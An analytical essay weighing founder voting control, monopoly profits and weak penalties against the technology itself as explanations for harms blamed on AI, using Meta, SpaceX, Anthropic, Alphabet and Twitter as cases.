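# Founder control, monopoly profits and weak accountability as explanations for harms blamed on AI

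## The claim, and who controls the largest technology companies

Many of the harms blamed on artificial intelligence happen at a few very large companies. Some of those companies have a founder whom the other shareholders cannot outvote, and some earn profits that rivals have been unable to compete away. Proponents of the governance explanation think the harms come less from the technology than from who controls a company, how protected its profits are and how weakly it is held to account. If they are right, the useful remedies lie in corporate law, competition law and liability, and rules about AI models are at best a supplement. Opponents blame AI itself or competition, which puts pressure on every firm regardless of who runs it.

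### Four explanations of one harm

Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, changed its privacy policy so that it could use a wide range of personal data to develop AI, after pausing the plan for roughly a year. The National Legal and Policy Center, an advocacy group, complained about this in a proposal included in Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026), the document a company sends its shareholders before the annual vote. The group asked for a yearly report on the risks of unethical data use. Meta's board advised shareholders to vote no, saying the company already reviews privacy risks and explains its practices publicly. Whether the policy does harm is debatable, but if it does, the harm is that people lose control over things they posted for quite different purposes.

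A critic of founder control would point out that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder, chairman and chief executive, commands about 61% of the votes, so the request could pass only if he wanted it to. Replacing the directors who opposed it would also require his support. This is the founder-control explanation, the version of the governance explanation that blames leaders whom nobody can outvote or remove. Michelotti (2025), in *Concentration of Power in the Broligarch Era*, similarly argues that Zuckerberg can make product and investment decisions whether or not they suit shareholders, users or society.

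The monopoly explanation starts from how hard it is for users to leave. Someone who dislikes a policy on Facebook or Instagram can close their account, but their friends and relatives will not all leave with them. A company in that position has market power, the ability to raise prices or lower quality without losing so many customers that the change becomes unprofitable. It may also earn rent, which is profit above what a competitive market would allow, and can spend it on an AI program that does not yet cover its costs.

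Under the market-pressure explanation, neither Zuckerberg nor Meta's size matters much. Every company that trains models wants more data than its rivals have, and one that held back on ethical grounds would fall behind. The advocacy group lends this some support by warning in its own proposal that the public internet may no longer meet developers' demand for good material. The technology explanation doesn't depend on the profit motive either. Current models learn from enormous quantities of human writing and images, so a charity or government ministry building one would be tempted by the same data.

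Meta's conduct fits all four accounts. A single case nearly always does, because the founder, market position, competitors and technology are all present at any one company.

The governance explanation has a strong and a weak version, and its defenders do not always distinguish them. The strong version is that AI is incidental, and the same company would have done something comparable with whatever tools it had. Meta's record gives this some support. The proposal also cites a €1.2 billion fine for breaching European data protection law, in a case about transfers of users' data to the United States, not the training of models. The weak version is that AI is the means, and governance determines how a company uses it. On this reading, AI made old posts newly valuable, and the people in control chose to take that value.

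The strong claim is easy to challenge, since any harm that only AI makes possible counts against it. Almost everyone could accept some version of the weak claim. Most of the disagreement is therefore about how much of a given harm would go away if someone else ran the company or if it had to compete for customers.

### A two-way test

Two comparisons help to test whether founder control and monopoly explain a harm blamed on AI. The first is between companies that deploy similar AI but differ in whether they have a controlling founder or a dominant market position. If they all produce the harm at similar rates, founder control and monopoly are poor explanations. Market pressure and the technology remain as possible explanations, and studying a developer outside commercial competition can help to distinguish them. The second comparison is between a company's AI products and its older ones.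 If the company did much the same thing before it used AI of this kind, the technology is a weaker explanation.

Neither comparison is an experiment. Nobody assigns founders to companies at random, and founders who insist on keeping control may also prefer certain kinds of business. There are few large companies to compare, and laws and public attention change between the earlier product and the later one. A consistent pattern across several harms should carry more weight than any one pair of companies.

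Even with better data, the question of whether the owner or the model is to blame may have no single answer, because both can be necessary causes. Suppose a harm affects 100 people a year and requires both a certain kind of model and an owner willing to release it without safeguards. Replacing the owner with one who would not do so would prevent all 100 cases, and so would withdrawing the model. If each cause is held responsible for the cases its removal would prevent, the total is 200, twice the number that occurred. The blame could be split evenly, but that split would be an accounting convention rather than something learned from the evidence.

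The opposite case, in which either cause is enough by itself, is just as awkward. Suppose Zuckerberg wants the data for his own reasons, and competition would force any successor to take it anyway. Removing him would change nothing, and neither would relaxing the competition while he stays. Testing each cause alone would make it seem to have no effect, though together they account for the whole outcome.

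For policy, the more useful question is whether it is easier to change a company's specific practices or who controls it. That question has an answer, at least in principle, but the answer has to account for side effects. A rule that requires consent before a company trains on personal data affects only that practice, and lawmakers must write another rule for the next problem. A change in who controls the company affects every decision it makes, including good ones. Defenders of the governance explanation see that breadth as an advantage, while critics think it makes the remedy too imprecise. Moral and legal responsibility is a separate matter, since a court may reasonably hold a company liable for a harm that engineers could have prevented more easily than shareholders could.

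### How a minority of the shares becomes a majority of the votes

A share usually gives its owner a claim on part of the company's value and a vote. Shareholders vote mainly to elect the board of directors, which appoints and dismisses the chief executive. With one vote per share, a founder must own more than half the shares to be sure of winning. *The Social Costs (and Benefits) of Dual-Class Stock* (Shill, 2023) notes that when shareholders sued to stop Henry Ford from building a vast new factory, he already owned most of the stock and did not need to persuade anyone.

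Dual-class shares remove that requirement. A company issues two or more kinds of stock, one with many more votes per share. Founders keep the high-vote shares and the public buys the rest. According to Shill, Henry Ford's descendants hold about 2% of the carmaker's equity and 40% of its votes.

At Meta, Class A shares carry one vote and Class B shares carry ten. Zuckerberg owns nearly all of Class B, about 13% of the company. Out of every 100 shares he therefore has 13 with ten votes each, or 130 votes, and everyone else has 87:

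$$\frac{13 \times 10}{13 \times 10 + 87} = \frac{130}{217} \approx 60\%$$

Most of the gap between this and the reported 61% comes from rounding. Meta listed about 2,196 million Class A and 342 million Class B shares in April 2026, which puts Zuckerberg's stake nearer 13.5% and his share of the votes at 60.8%. If a founder owns a fraction *e* of a company, all of it in shares with *k* votes each, and everyone else holds one-vote shares, the founder's share of the votes is *ke* / (*ke* + 1 − *e*). With ten votes per share, this exceeds one half once *e* is above one eleventh, so a founder who owns just over 9% of a company can win every ordinary vote.

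Selling shares and issuing new ones can both reduce such a majority. A Class B share becomes a one-vote Class A share when its owner sells it (Gioino, 2026, *Zuckerberg owns 13% of Meta but controls 61% of its votes*). On the April figures, Zuckerberg could sell roughly a third of his stake before his share of the votes fell to half. New Class A shares also dilute his voting power, but slowly. Gerut (2026) reported in *Zuckerberg told Meta directors he might leave California* that Meta could have raised about $700 billion in new equity before he lost his majority.

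According to Meta's *Schedule 14C Information Statement* (2026), the company will create a non-voting Class C share in January 2027 and give shareholders one for each share they hold. Meta can then raise money by selling Class C shares, and Zuckerberg can sell some of his, without reducing his voting power. An agreement with the company initially limits him to selling a fifth of his new shares, or about a tenth of his total stake. Selling that many would reduce his stake from 13.5% of Meta's value to around 12% and leave him with 61% of the votes. A committee of independent directors negotiated the terms. Entities that Zuckerberg controls, which together hold 56.1% of the votes, gave the shareholder approval, and Meta asked no other shareholder to vote. *Meta shareholders sue Zuckerberg to block his non-voting share plan* (Dina, 2026) reports that some shareholders have sued to block the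 plan.

Someone in Zuckerberg's position is a controlling shareholder, meaning a person or group with enough votes to decide director elections and most other shareholder votes. Independent shareholders, meaning everyone except the controlling shareholder and allied insiders, can object and still be outvoted. This power has limits, because courts hold controlling shareholders to certain duties towards the other shareholders, as Shill notes, and regulators can act regardless of how shareholders vote.

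Economists worry about the gap between votes and ownership because a controlling founder bears only part of the losses from his mistakes. If a pet project destroys $100 of Meta's value, Zuckerberg loses about $13 and the other shareholders lose $87. A respectable counterargument is that a dominant owner solves an older problem. In *SpaceX's supervoting shares put a decades-old governance debate back in play*, Tian and Sonnenfeld (2026) point out that the classic fear in corporate law was of hired managers who own no stock and answer to millions of scattered shareholders.

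Both sides of that argument concern shareholders' money. Harms blamed on AI are mostly externalities, costs that fall on people outside the transaction that causes them, and Shill's main contribution is to consider dual-class shares from those outsiders' point of view. Shill concludes that stronger investor voice would not be enough. The difficulty for the founder-control explanation is that independent shareholders also profit from a practice that hurts users and makes money, and it is far from obvious that they would vote to stop it.

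### Who controls what

Founder control of this kind used to be unusual. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, cites figures from finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 41% of the companies that went public in the United States in 2025, including 15 of 31 technology companies, had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years.

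SpaceX gives its founder more control than Meta does. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the same one-vote and ten-vote shares, but SpaceX's ten-vote class can also elect a majority of the board on its own. Only that class can remove Elon Musk as chief executive or chairman, and Musk holds most of it. Fortune (2026) quoted a protest letter from fund overseers, who observed that Musk can be removed only if he votes for it himself. SpaceX is now also an AI developer. Musk's xAI bought the social network X in March 2025, and SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, so Musk's votes control the rockets, the network and the AI models.

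Musk's economic stake is less clear. The fund overseers put it at 42%, with 79% of the votes. investingLive (2026) reported later figures from SpaceX's filing, which gave Musk 12.3% of the one-vote shares, 93.6% of the ten-vote shares and 85.1% of all votes. If SpaceX had no other classes of stock, these figures imply that Musk held about half the company just before it went public.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gives its founders voting control through a different device. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a single special share, held by a company that the seven co-founders own, which always carries 50.1% of the votes but has no claim on Anthropic's value. The founders' ordinary shares carry additional votes. Together they own 12.6% of the company, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic IPO* (2026). They could give away nearly all of their stock and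 keep control, whereas a founder at Meta who sells enough stock eventually loses control. They have pledged to donate 80%, though Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Here’s who’s getting the richest from Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO*, notes that the pledge is not legally binding. Despite their votes, the founders cannot choose most of the board, because a separate trust does that.

In June 2026, OpenAI confidentially filed its own paperwork to go public, according to ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026). OpenAI's figure in the table comes from its October 2025 restructuring, when it announced that its nonprofit foundation held about 26% of the company and Microsoft about 27%. The foundation appoints the board despite its minority stake. Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia have one vote per share and no shareholder close to a majority. The Alphabet and Snap figures are the oldest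 in the table, though Michelotti still put Alphabet's founders above 50% of the votes in June 2025.

| Company | Controlling or leading holder | Share of value | Share of votes | Date and source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | 13.5% | 60.8% | April 2026, Meta |
| Alphabet (Google) | Larry Page and Sergey Brin | under 12% | 51.3% | April 2023, Shill |
| Snap | Evan Spiegel and Bobby Murphy | about 9% | 99% | February 2023, Shill |
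| SpaceX (with xAI and X) | Elon Musk | 42% to about 50% | 85.1% | May 2026, Fortune and investingLive |
| Anthropic | Seven co-founders | 12.6% | at least 50.1% | November 2026, 24/7 Wall St. |
| OpenAI | OpenAI Foundation | about 26% | appoints the board | October 2025, OpenAI's announcement |
| Amazon | Jeff Bezos, without control | 10.8% | about 10.8% | June 2025, Michelotti |
| Microsoft | None | one vote per share | one vote per share | |
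| Nvidia | None | one vote per share | one vote per share | |

Not every company in the table combines founder control of votes with dominance of a market. Alphabet has both. A US federal judge ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, and another ruled against it over advertising technology in April 2025. Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon have no controlling founder, but Nvidia sells most of the chips that train AI models, Microsoft has long dominated office software and desktop operating systems, and Amazon leads in American online retail and in cloud computing.

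Meta is the company whose monopoly status is disputed. It kept 41% of its 2025 revenue as operating profit and reported 3.58 billion daily users, and both figures suggest market power. But in November 2025 a federal judge rejected the US government's claim that Meta held a monopoly in social networking, partly because of competition from TikTok. Monopoly power would likely produce a high margin, but a very good product can too.

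Snap's founders have the strongest voting control in the table, but the company has no dominant market position. SpaceX dominates rocket launches but not AI, where xAI competes with larger rivals; the combined company lost $4.9 billion in 2025, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic are leaders in AI models, but they compete with each other and with Google for the same customers. Anthropic also depends on stronger companies. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* that Anthropic has committed to spend at least $231 billion with the two companies over roughly the next decade, and that about 44% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came through cloud providers' marketplaces. Amazon and Google own 28% of Anthropic but have no votes. Their leverage over it comes from computing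 power and access to customers, which a table of voting rights does not measure.

These differences make the two-way test possible. Meta and Snap both run social apps under founders whom no one can outvote, but only Meta has anything like a dominant position, so a harm common to both is hard to attribute to monopoly. Amazon and Alphabet are both giants that sell cloud computing and AI, but only Alphabet's founders control the vote, so a harm that appeared equally at both would be hard to attribute to founder control.

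## The case for founder control as the cause

Most research on dual-class shares is about whether they are good for investors. Shill is more interested in how they affect everyone else. At an ordinary company, shareholders can vote out the directors, and a buyer can take over a badly run firm and dismiss its managers. A controlling owner with one vote per share also has a lot of personal wealth at stake. These checks are imperfect, but they give an executive some reason to avoid behaviour that might disgrace the company. A dual-class founder escapes most of them. Investors can still sell their stock but cannot make the founder change course.

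### Frolics and exploits

Shill divides the resulting social costs into "frolics" and "exploits". In a frolic, the founder uses the company for something that has little to do with the business idea investors agreed to protect. Shill imagines a firm called Snap Lobby, which has Snap's share structure and two founders who stop paying for employees' contraception on religious grounds. The employees bear the cost, but the decision barely affects profits, so investors have little reason to object even if they notice it.

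In an exploit, the founder uses secure control to build an enormous company, then uses its size in ways that benefit the business but hurt the public, for example by funding politicians who oppose regulating it. Shill's real example is Google, which raised its American lobbying spending by 27% in 2021 while under pressure over privacy and competition. Shareholders gain from an exploit, so giving them more votes would not obviously prevent it.

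American courts rarely second-guess a board's business decisions, and the Supreme Court has given companies political speech rights without regard to how their shares are divided. Founders who control their companies therefore get corporate legal protections for decisions that may be entirely personal.

Frolics are good evidence for the founder-control explanation because a removable manager would have less freedom to indulge in them. Exploits are weaker evidence. As Shill acknowledges, Apple, Exxon Mobil and General Motors also try to influence politics, and they do so without a dual-class founder. An exploit is distinctive because unequal votes are assumed to have helped the company grow larger than it otherwise would have. Founders make that claim in their prospectuses, and Shill accepts it only for the sake of argument.

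Shill also sets aside harms that are merely more common at dual-class companies, such as those that might come from a greater willingness to pursue profit regardless of the harm to society. That excludes much of what people blame on AI. Releasing an unsafe chatbot to beat a rival is not a frolic, and it may have nothing to do with political influence. Shill discusses one closer case, Amnesty International's accusation that Facebook's algorithms contributed substantially to human rights violations against the Rohingya in Myanmar. He thinks it unwise to expect shareholders to curb profitable practices of that sort.

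The same share structure can benefit society. Some founders might never take a company public if that meant giving up control, and a protected founder can persist with an idea that the market does not yet understand. If the idea works, customers and taxpayers share in the gains. In an older example, some commentators believe the large American newspapers adopted two classes of stock so that owners could make editorial decisions for reasons other than money. Shill takes no position on whether the benefits exceed the costs, in general or at any particular company.

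### What a 13% stake does to incentives

Suppose a founder owns 13% of a company and controls its votes. He is considering something that will cost the company $10 billion in penalties but is worth $2 billion to him personally, perhaps in political influence or the pleasure of seeing a favourite project built. His share of the penalty is $1.3 billion, so he gains $700 million by going ahead. If he owned 51%, his share would be $5.1 billion and he would refuse.

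More generally, if the founder owns a fraction *e* of the company, receives a private gain *B* and imposes a net loss *L* on the company, he benefits whenever

$$B > eL$$

In this example, anyone who owned less than 20% of the company would go ahead. The numbers are invented, but the logic applies to any gap between votes and ownership.

The founder's small stake is dangerous mainly because his job is secure. A hired chief executive usually owns much less than 13%. One with 0.1% of the stock would bear only $10 million of the same penalty, so by this measure Zuckerberg has better incentives than most managers. But a board can dismiss a hired executive, who might lose far more from that than from the fall in the share price.

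The formula also leaves out the harm to outsiders. *L* includes only costs that reach the company, such as fines, legal settlements and lost customers. If a product does $50 billion of damage, costs the company $10 billion in penalties and earns it $12 billion, the company and its shareholders as a group are $2 billion better off. A founder might approve it, but so might any other profit-seeking owner. Founder control changes the decision only when the conduct loses money for the company and the founder wants it anyway. Those losses can be large. With a private gain of $2 billion and a stake of 13%, the founder would tolerate a company loss of up to about $15 billion.

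According to Libbey (2026), in *Zuckerberg doesn't believe in delegation. His shareholders don't get a vote*, Meta has agreed to pay up to $18.59 billion over ten years to resolve litigation over social media and teenagers' mental health. Zuckerberg's stake exposes him to roughly $2.5 billion of that. The gap between his voting power and his ownership stake does not explain the disputed practices unless he got something from them worth more than this amount. He may have expected the practices to be profitable even after penalties, or he may have misjudged the risk, but other shareholders could have done the same.

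Combining a minority stake with voting control can also benefit the public. If a founder with a 13% stake refuses to launch a harmful product that would earn $1 billion, the refusal costs him $130 million, and nobody can fire him for it. A manager who answers to ordinary shareholders might be fired for the same decision. Control makes a founder's personal preferences matter more, which can help or harm the public depending on what they are.

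### What founders will do to keep control

The clearest disputes between founders and their investors have been about control itself. In 2012, Google's founders proposed a new class of non-voting shares, which would let the company issue stock without weakening their voting majority. Libbey reports that holders of ordinary Class A shares cast more than 85% of their votes against the proposal, but the founders' extra votes passed it. Shareholders sued, and Google settled by adding some governance protections and agreeing to possible compensation if the new shares traded at a discount. It issued the shares in April 2014.

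Facebook tried much the same thing in 2016. Shareholders with no personal interest in the outcome voted more than 70% of their shares against the plan, but Zuckerberg's votes were enough to approve it. Shareholders sued again, and this time the company abandoned the plan in September 2017, five days before the trial.

Meta announced its current plan for non-voting Class C shares in October 2026. The plan followed eight months of talks and 33 meetings of a special board committee, according to a company filing quoted in *Meta's forecasts show it must raise hundreds of billions* (Rijo, 2026). In May, management gave the board forecasts in which Meta would have to raise hundreds of billions of dollars over several years, starting as early as that autumn. Zuckerberg told the committee that he would not support a large share issue that reduced his voting power.

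According to the shareholders' complaint, which Dina describes, Zuckerberg asked in August for 20 non-voting shares per existing share and a pay package. If he had received the shares and been free to sell them all, his stake could have fallen from about 13.4% of Meta to about 0.6% while he kept 61% of the votes. He would then have borne only $64 million of a $10 billion penalty. The committee called the request "excessive", and its members discussed resigning, Gerut reports. They eventually settled on one new share per existing share. The deal also requires him to stay for eight years, Dina (2026) reports in *Zuckerberg would be ‘paying to serve’ under wealth tax, Meta says*. The directors had wanted terms that would eventually end his special voting control, but he refused.

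Part of the pressure came from a proposed wealth tax in California. Gioino put Zuckerberg's potential bill at $12 billion, which he might have had to pay by selling the shares that give him control. In their complaint, the plaintiffs accuse Zuckerberg of bullying the committee by threatening to leave the state. They call the threat empty because the tax would have applied to anyone who lived there on 1 January 2026. Voters rejected the tax in November, but the share plan stayed in place.

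Meta's defence is that a committee of independent directors recommended the plan and the full board approved it unanimously. The committee favoured the plan partly because it feared that investors would have less money left for Meta if the company waited, since Alphabet, SpaceX, Anthropic and OpenAI were all raising money for AI. Meta's spending makes that concern believable. In the third quarter of 2026 it invested $34.9 billion in facilities and equipment, and its free cash flow, the cash left after such investment, was negative $2.1 billion.

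But Meta didn't need non-voting shares to raise capital. By its own estimate, it could have sold about $700 billion of ordinary stock before Zuckerberg lost his majority. It appears not to have done so because he was unwilling to accept even a smaller majority. This is good evidence that he values control enough to limit how Meta raises money, and it makes the large private gain in the earlier example more plausible.

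Meta has agreed not to issue the shares while the case continues, Scott (2026) reports in *April Delaware Trial Will Decide Whether Meta Can Shield Zuckerberg's Voting Power*. The court has combined ten shareholder lawsuits and is due to try them in April 2027. The change to Meta's charter will still take effect on 19 January, according to Dobler (2026) in *Meta setzt die Ausgabe der C-Aktien während der Klagen aus*. The same Delaware court recently blocked a restructuring meant to preserve the founders' control of Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, although Law360's *Catching Up With Delaware's Chancery Court* notes that Cloudflare may seek an immediate review. Shareholders can evidently still take a founder to court when they cannot outvote him. But these plaintiffs are investors protecting their own rights, and someone harmed by one of Meta's products would need a different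 kind of claim.

### What other shareholders would do with the votes

Founder control can explain harm to the public only if other shareholders want less of that harm. Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales offered a reason they might in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (2017). They argued that companies should not simply make as much money as possible and leave good works to their shareholders when preventing damage is much cheaper than repairing it. In their example, shareholders who worry about mass shootings may prefer that a retailer stop selling high-capacity gun magazines, since donating the profits to gun control could achieve much less.

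Eleonora Broccardo, Hart and Zingales developed the argument in *Exit versus Voice* (2022), which compares voting with selling shares or boycotting products. Suppose a safeguard would cost a company $100 million and spare the public $300 million of harm. Someone who owns a millionth of the company would lose $100 if the safeguard were adopted. Even a slightly public-spirited person might accept that if their vote could decide the matter. Selling the shares would do less, because a less scrupulous investor could buy them. In the paper's model, voting produces the best outcome for society if most investors are diversified and care at least a little about other people. A founder with most of the votes can prevent that outcome.

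Meta's 2026 annual meeting provides a rough test. Meta's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) gives the total votes on each proposal but does not separate Zuckerberg's from other shareholders'. It does give the number of Class B shares at the meeting, which have ten votes each and carried about 3.42 billion votes. Zuckerberg owns nearly all of them. If every Class B vote went against the shareholder proposals, as the board recommended, subtracting those votes from the total against each proposal gives an estimate of how the other shareholders voted.

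| Shareholder proposal, May 2026 | Support among all votes | Estimated support excluding Class B |
|---|---|---|
| Annual vote on executive pay | 27% | 87% |
| Dual-class share structure | 26% | 85% |
| Disclosure of votes by share class | 20% | 65% |
| Report on oversight of AI data use | 10% | 33% |
| Report on climate commitments | 7% | 22% |
| Report on antisemitism and hate | 7% | 21% |
| Data protection assessment of AI chatbots | 7% | 21% |
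| Report on human rights checks | 4% | 14% |
| Report on linking executive pay to child safety | 3% | 11% |

The estimates, which exclude abstentions, show that other shareholders overwhelmingly wanted more power over the company and that Zuckerberg's votes stopped them. But most of them also opposed each proposal about harm to users or the wider public. For example, Zuckerberg alone could have defeated the National Legal and Policy Center's proposal on AI data, but about two thirds of the other votes were against it too.

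The director elections support the same conclusion. Assuming that all Class B votes went to the board's nominees, about 79% of the other votes supported Zuckerberg's re-election as a director, and about 56% opposed John Elkann, who kept his seat. Founder control therefore decided who sat on Meta's board, but the shareholders it overrode were not trying to remove the founder.

These votes are an imperfect measure of how much shareholders care about harm. A shareholder can want safer products and still think another report would be useless. Funds hold much of the stock on behalf of savers, and a fund manager who sees the job as maximising returns may vote differently from how those savers would. Broccardo and colleagues' argument works best when the people who care about the outcome control the votes. Shareholders might also take proposals more seriously at a company where they could win.

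Support for social proposals at Meta was once much higher. The campaign group behind a 2021 proposal on harmful content calculated that 63.1% of independent shareholders had supported it, though it received only 19% of all votes. The group had an interest in publicising a high figure, and its proposal was not identical to any of those in 2026. Still, 63.1% is far above the 21% for the 2026 report on hate. In 2021, founder control may well have blocked a proposal that most other investors wanted. By 2026 it was blocking much less, even though Zuckerberg's voting power had hardly changed.

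Amazon, which had no controlling founder, offers a comparison. In 2019 its shareholders voted on whether it should stop selling Rekognition, its facial recognition software, to governments unless the board concluded that the sales did not contribute to human rights violations. Amazon reported that about 2% of votes supported the restriction, while a milder request for an independent study of the risks received about 27%. Jeff Bezos held a sizeable minority of the votes but could not have defeated either proposal alone, so the other shareholders were free to restrain this controversial use of AI and chose not to.

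This evidence weakens a simple version of the founder-control explanation but does not rule the explanation out, because shareholders influence companies in ways other than voting. Directors who fear losing their seats may settle a complaint before it reaches a vote, and a chief executive may avoid a scandal that would make investors impatient. Annual meeting results would not show these effects, so researchers need to compare how companies behave.

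### Comparing companies and changing the owner

Founders choose their share structures, and Shill doubts that researchers can reliably separate the effect of a structure from the effect of the kind of founder who wants it. The same problem affects claims that dual-class companies are more innovative.

The evidence on investors' losses is better than the evidence on public harm. *Agency Problems at Dual-Class Companies* (2009), by Ronald Masulis, Cong Wang and Fei Xie, compared American dual-class firms by how far insiders' share of the votes exceeded their share of ownership. Where the gap was wider, chief executives were paid more, companies were more likely to make acquisitions that reduced shareholder value, and outside investors placed a lower value on each dollar of cash the company held. These findings fit the insiders' incentives, though they concern money that insiders take or waste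 at other investors' expense.

Ratings of corporate social responsibility could be used to extend such work to the public, but the agencies that produce them disagree about which companies are responsible. Florian Berg, Julian Kölbel and Roberto Rigobon compared six agencies in *Aggregate Confusion* (2022) and found an average correlation of 0.54 between their ratings. Many ratings also give credit for policies and disclosures, so a social network could score well by publishing a good privacy policy while its recommendation system did considerable damage. A correlation between dual-class shares and low ratings would be suggestive, but researchers could infer little from it about how many people a company had hurt.

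Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter in October 2022 comes closer to a natural experiment. The owner changed overnight, while the network, most of its users and its basic technology initially stayed the same. Any effect of founder control or an owner's character should therefore be easier to see there than in a comparison of different companies.

*X under Musk's leadership* (2025), by Daniel Hickey and colleagues, measured hate speech on the platform from the start of 2022 to June 2023. The weekly rate was about 50% higher after Musk bought the platform than in the months before, and the increase lasted until at least May 2023. Racist, homophobic and transphobic posts all became more common. Likes on hateful posts rose as well, so the change was probably not confined to a few accounts with few readers. Musk had promised to defeat automated spam, but the researchers found no reduction in activity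 by inauthentic accounts.

They cautioned that they could not attribute the 50% rise to any particular policy. It began shortly before Musk took over, when his offer was already public, and some users may have been testing what they thought he would allow. The company then cut much of its staff and restored many suspended accounts. Those decisions count as effects of the change in ownership, but the publicity around Musk may have attracted hateful users whatever he did. Without a similar platform that kept its old owner for comparison, there is no good way to know how much of the rise would have happened anyway.

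Musk supplied most of the equity for the Twitter purchase himself, so he bore a large share of the losses when advertisers left. In July 2023 he said that advertising revenue had fallen by about half. A founder who keeps control with a small stake, by contrast, leaves other investors to bear the losses from his mistakes. The case suggests that who runs a platform can matter a great deal, but it provides little evidence that the gap between votes and ownership causes the harm.

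Equal voting rights would not have prevented the change either. Before the sale, Twitter had one vote per share and no controlling shareholder. Musk offered $54.20 a share, well above the stock's price before he began buying it, and shareholders approved the sale with more than 98% of the votes cast.

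## The case for monopoly profits and weak penalties as the cause

A founder who cannot be outvoted still needs money for his plans. Musk paid for much of Twitter himself, but most of what Meta and Google spend on AI has come from advertising, a business rivals have found very hard to take from them. Proponents of the monopoly explanation think advertising profits matter more than founders' voting rights, because a company with such profits can neglect its users, waste money and pay its fines without endangering itself.

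### How protected profits could lead to harm

According to this argument, a company can profit from treating its users worse when they have no good alternative. Suppose 100 million people use a free app that earns $50 a year from each of them in advertising. The company could raise that to $55 by collecting more data about them, but they would dislike the change. If 15 million people leave in response, revenue falls from $5 billion to about $4.7 billion. If everyone's friends are on the app and only 3 million leave, revenue rises to more than $5.3 billion.

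In 2020, Google studied what would happen if it made its search results significantly worse, and concluded that it would not lose search revenue. A federal judge later cited that study as evidence of monopoly power. The study does not show that Google made its results worse on purpose.

The economist John Hicks suspected that many monopolists would not bother to exploit their position fully. "The best of all monopoly profits is a quiet life," he wrote in 1935. On this view, a protected company does harm mostly through neglect, since its managers can ignore a problem for years and still have a good business. *Does Corporate Governance Matter in Competitive Industries?* (2010), by Xavier Giroud and Holger Mueller, found some support for this in American state laws that made hostile takeovers harder. After the laws passed, operating performance fell at companies that faced little competition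 and barely changed at companies that faced a lot. Protection from investors apparently did damage mainly where managers were also safe from rivals, so founder control and monopoly may be worse together than either is alone. But the study measured performance by profitability, which does not show whether a company is doing something harmful efficiently.

In *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow* (1986), Michael Jensen argued that managers with more cash than good projects tend to spend it anyway, because running a bigger company brings them more power and usually more pay. His main example was the oil industry, which earned enormous profits after the price rises of the 1970s and spent much of the money on unprofitable exploration and on buying companies in unrelated businesses. Jensen thought debt could help, since interest payments leave managers less cash to spend and lenders ask questions about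 new projects.

Meta's Reality Labs, the division that makes virtual-reality headsets and smart glasses, looks like a modern example. It reported operating losses of about $77 billion from 2021 to 2025, which few companies without Meta's advertising business could have survived. But those losses fell on shareholders and did not affect most of the public. Explaining public harm requires the further claim that the same freedom to absorb losses lets a company persist with a harmful product that outside investors would have refused to fund.

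For AI, that freedom is shrinking. Meta's operations generated about $116 billion of cash in 2025, more than the $72 billion it invested in facilities and equipment. By the third quarter of 2026, cash from operations covered only 94% of such investment, so advertising still paid for nearly all of Meta's building, before any dividends. Meta had already sold $30 billion of bonds in October 2025, before the fundraising it now plans. By Jensen's reasoning, investors should now be asking harder questions, but they may not ask many because the advertising profits also reassure lenders.

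A company does not need monopoly profits to make a very large bet on AI. OpenAI and Anthropic had none and raised vast sums, though some of that money came from Microsoft, Amazon and Google, which had large monopoly profits.

Spare cash can also buy political influence. A company with monopoly profits has a particular reason to want that influence, since a rule that helped rivals enter its market could cost it those profits. But a much less profitable company could afford to lobby as much as Meta, which spent about $24 million on federal lobbying in 2024, when its operating profit was about $69 billion. Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict AI regulation, began in 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from backers including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, neither of whom had a monopoly to protect. Monopoly may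 better explain how much a company stands to lose from regulation than whether it can afford to fight it.

### Privacy as a form of quality

Economists usually look for monopoly power in prices, which is hard to do when the product is free. In *The Antitrust Case Against Facebook*, Srinivasan (2019) proposed looking at privacy instead. If users value privacy, a social network that takes it away lowers the quality of its product. Srinivasan argued that the extra surveillance was the rent Facebook collected in place of a higher price.

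Her evidence is mainly historical. When Facebook started in 2004, it was competing with MySpace, where profiles were public by default. MySpace soon had a reputation for being unsafe for children. Facebook initially admitted only people with a university email address and showed their profiles only to friends and classmates. It also promised not to use cookies, small files that let a website recognise a returning browser, to collect private information. In 2007 it launched Beacon, which showed users' activity on other websites to their friends, but it backed down after protests. It retreated from tracking again in 2010. It began using people's activity elsewhere on the web to target advertising only in 2014, when it had more than a billion users and most of its early rivals had gone.

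Zuckerberg was in charge throughout, so founder control cannot by itself explain why Facebook backed down in 2007 but not in 2014. New technology is also an unlikely explanation, because cookies date from the 1990s. Srinivasan's explanation is that by 2014 dissatisfied users no longer had a good alternative.

Facebook had also gone public in 2012 and was under pressure to increase its revenue. People had moved to smartphones, and tracking had become normal across the advertising industry. A company with strong rivals might have made the same decision in those circumstances.

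Later events are a harder test of this argument. If a lack of competition caused the surveillance, new competition should have reduced it. TikTok became a serious rival, but Meta did not go back to its old promise. In 2021 Apple began requiring iPhone apps to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites. Many people refused, and Meta estimated that the change would cost it about $10 billion of revenue in 2022. This supports Srinivasan's belief that people value privacy when they have a convenient way to choose it. But the choice came from Apple, itself a giant, and not from a rival social network. Networks funded by advertising compete for advertisers, who want the data, as well as for users.

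### Charging for attention

A second theory of rent concerns the algorithms that rank what people see, a form of AI in wide use long before chatbots. O'Reilly, Strauss and Mazzucato (2024) argued in *Algorithmic attention rents* that as a platform grows, its control over users' attention lets it take more from everyone who depends on it. Users get worse results, while suppliers and advertisers pay to reach them.

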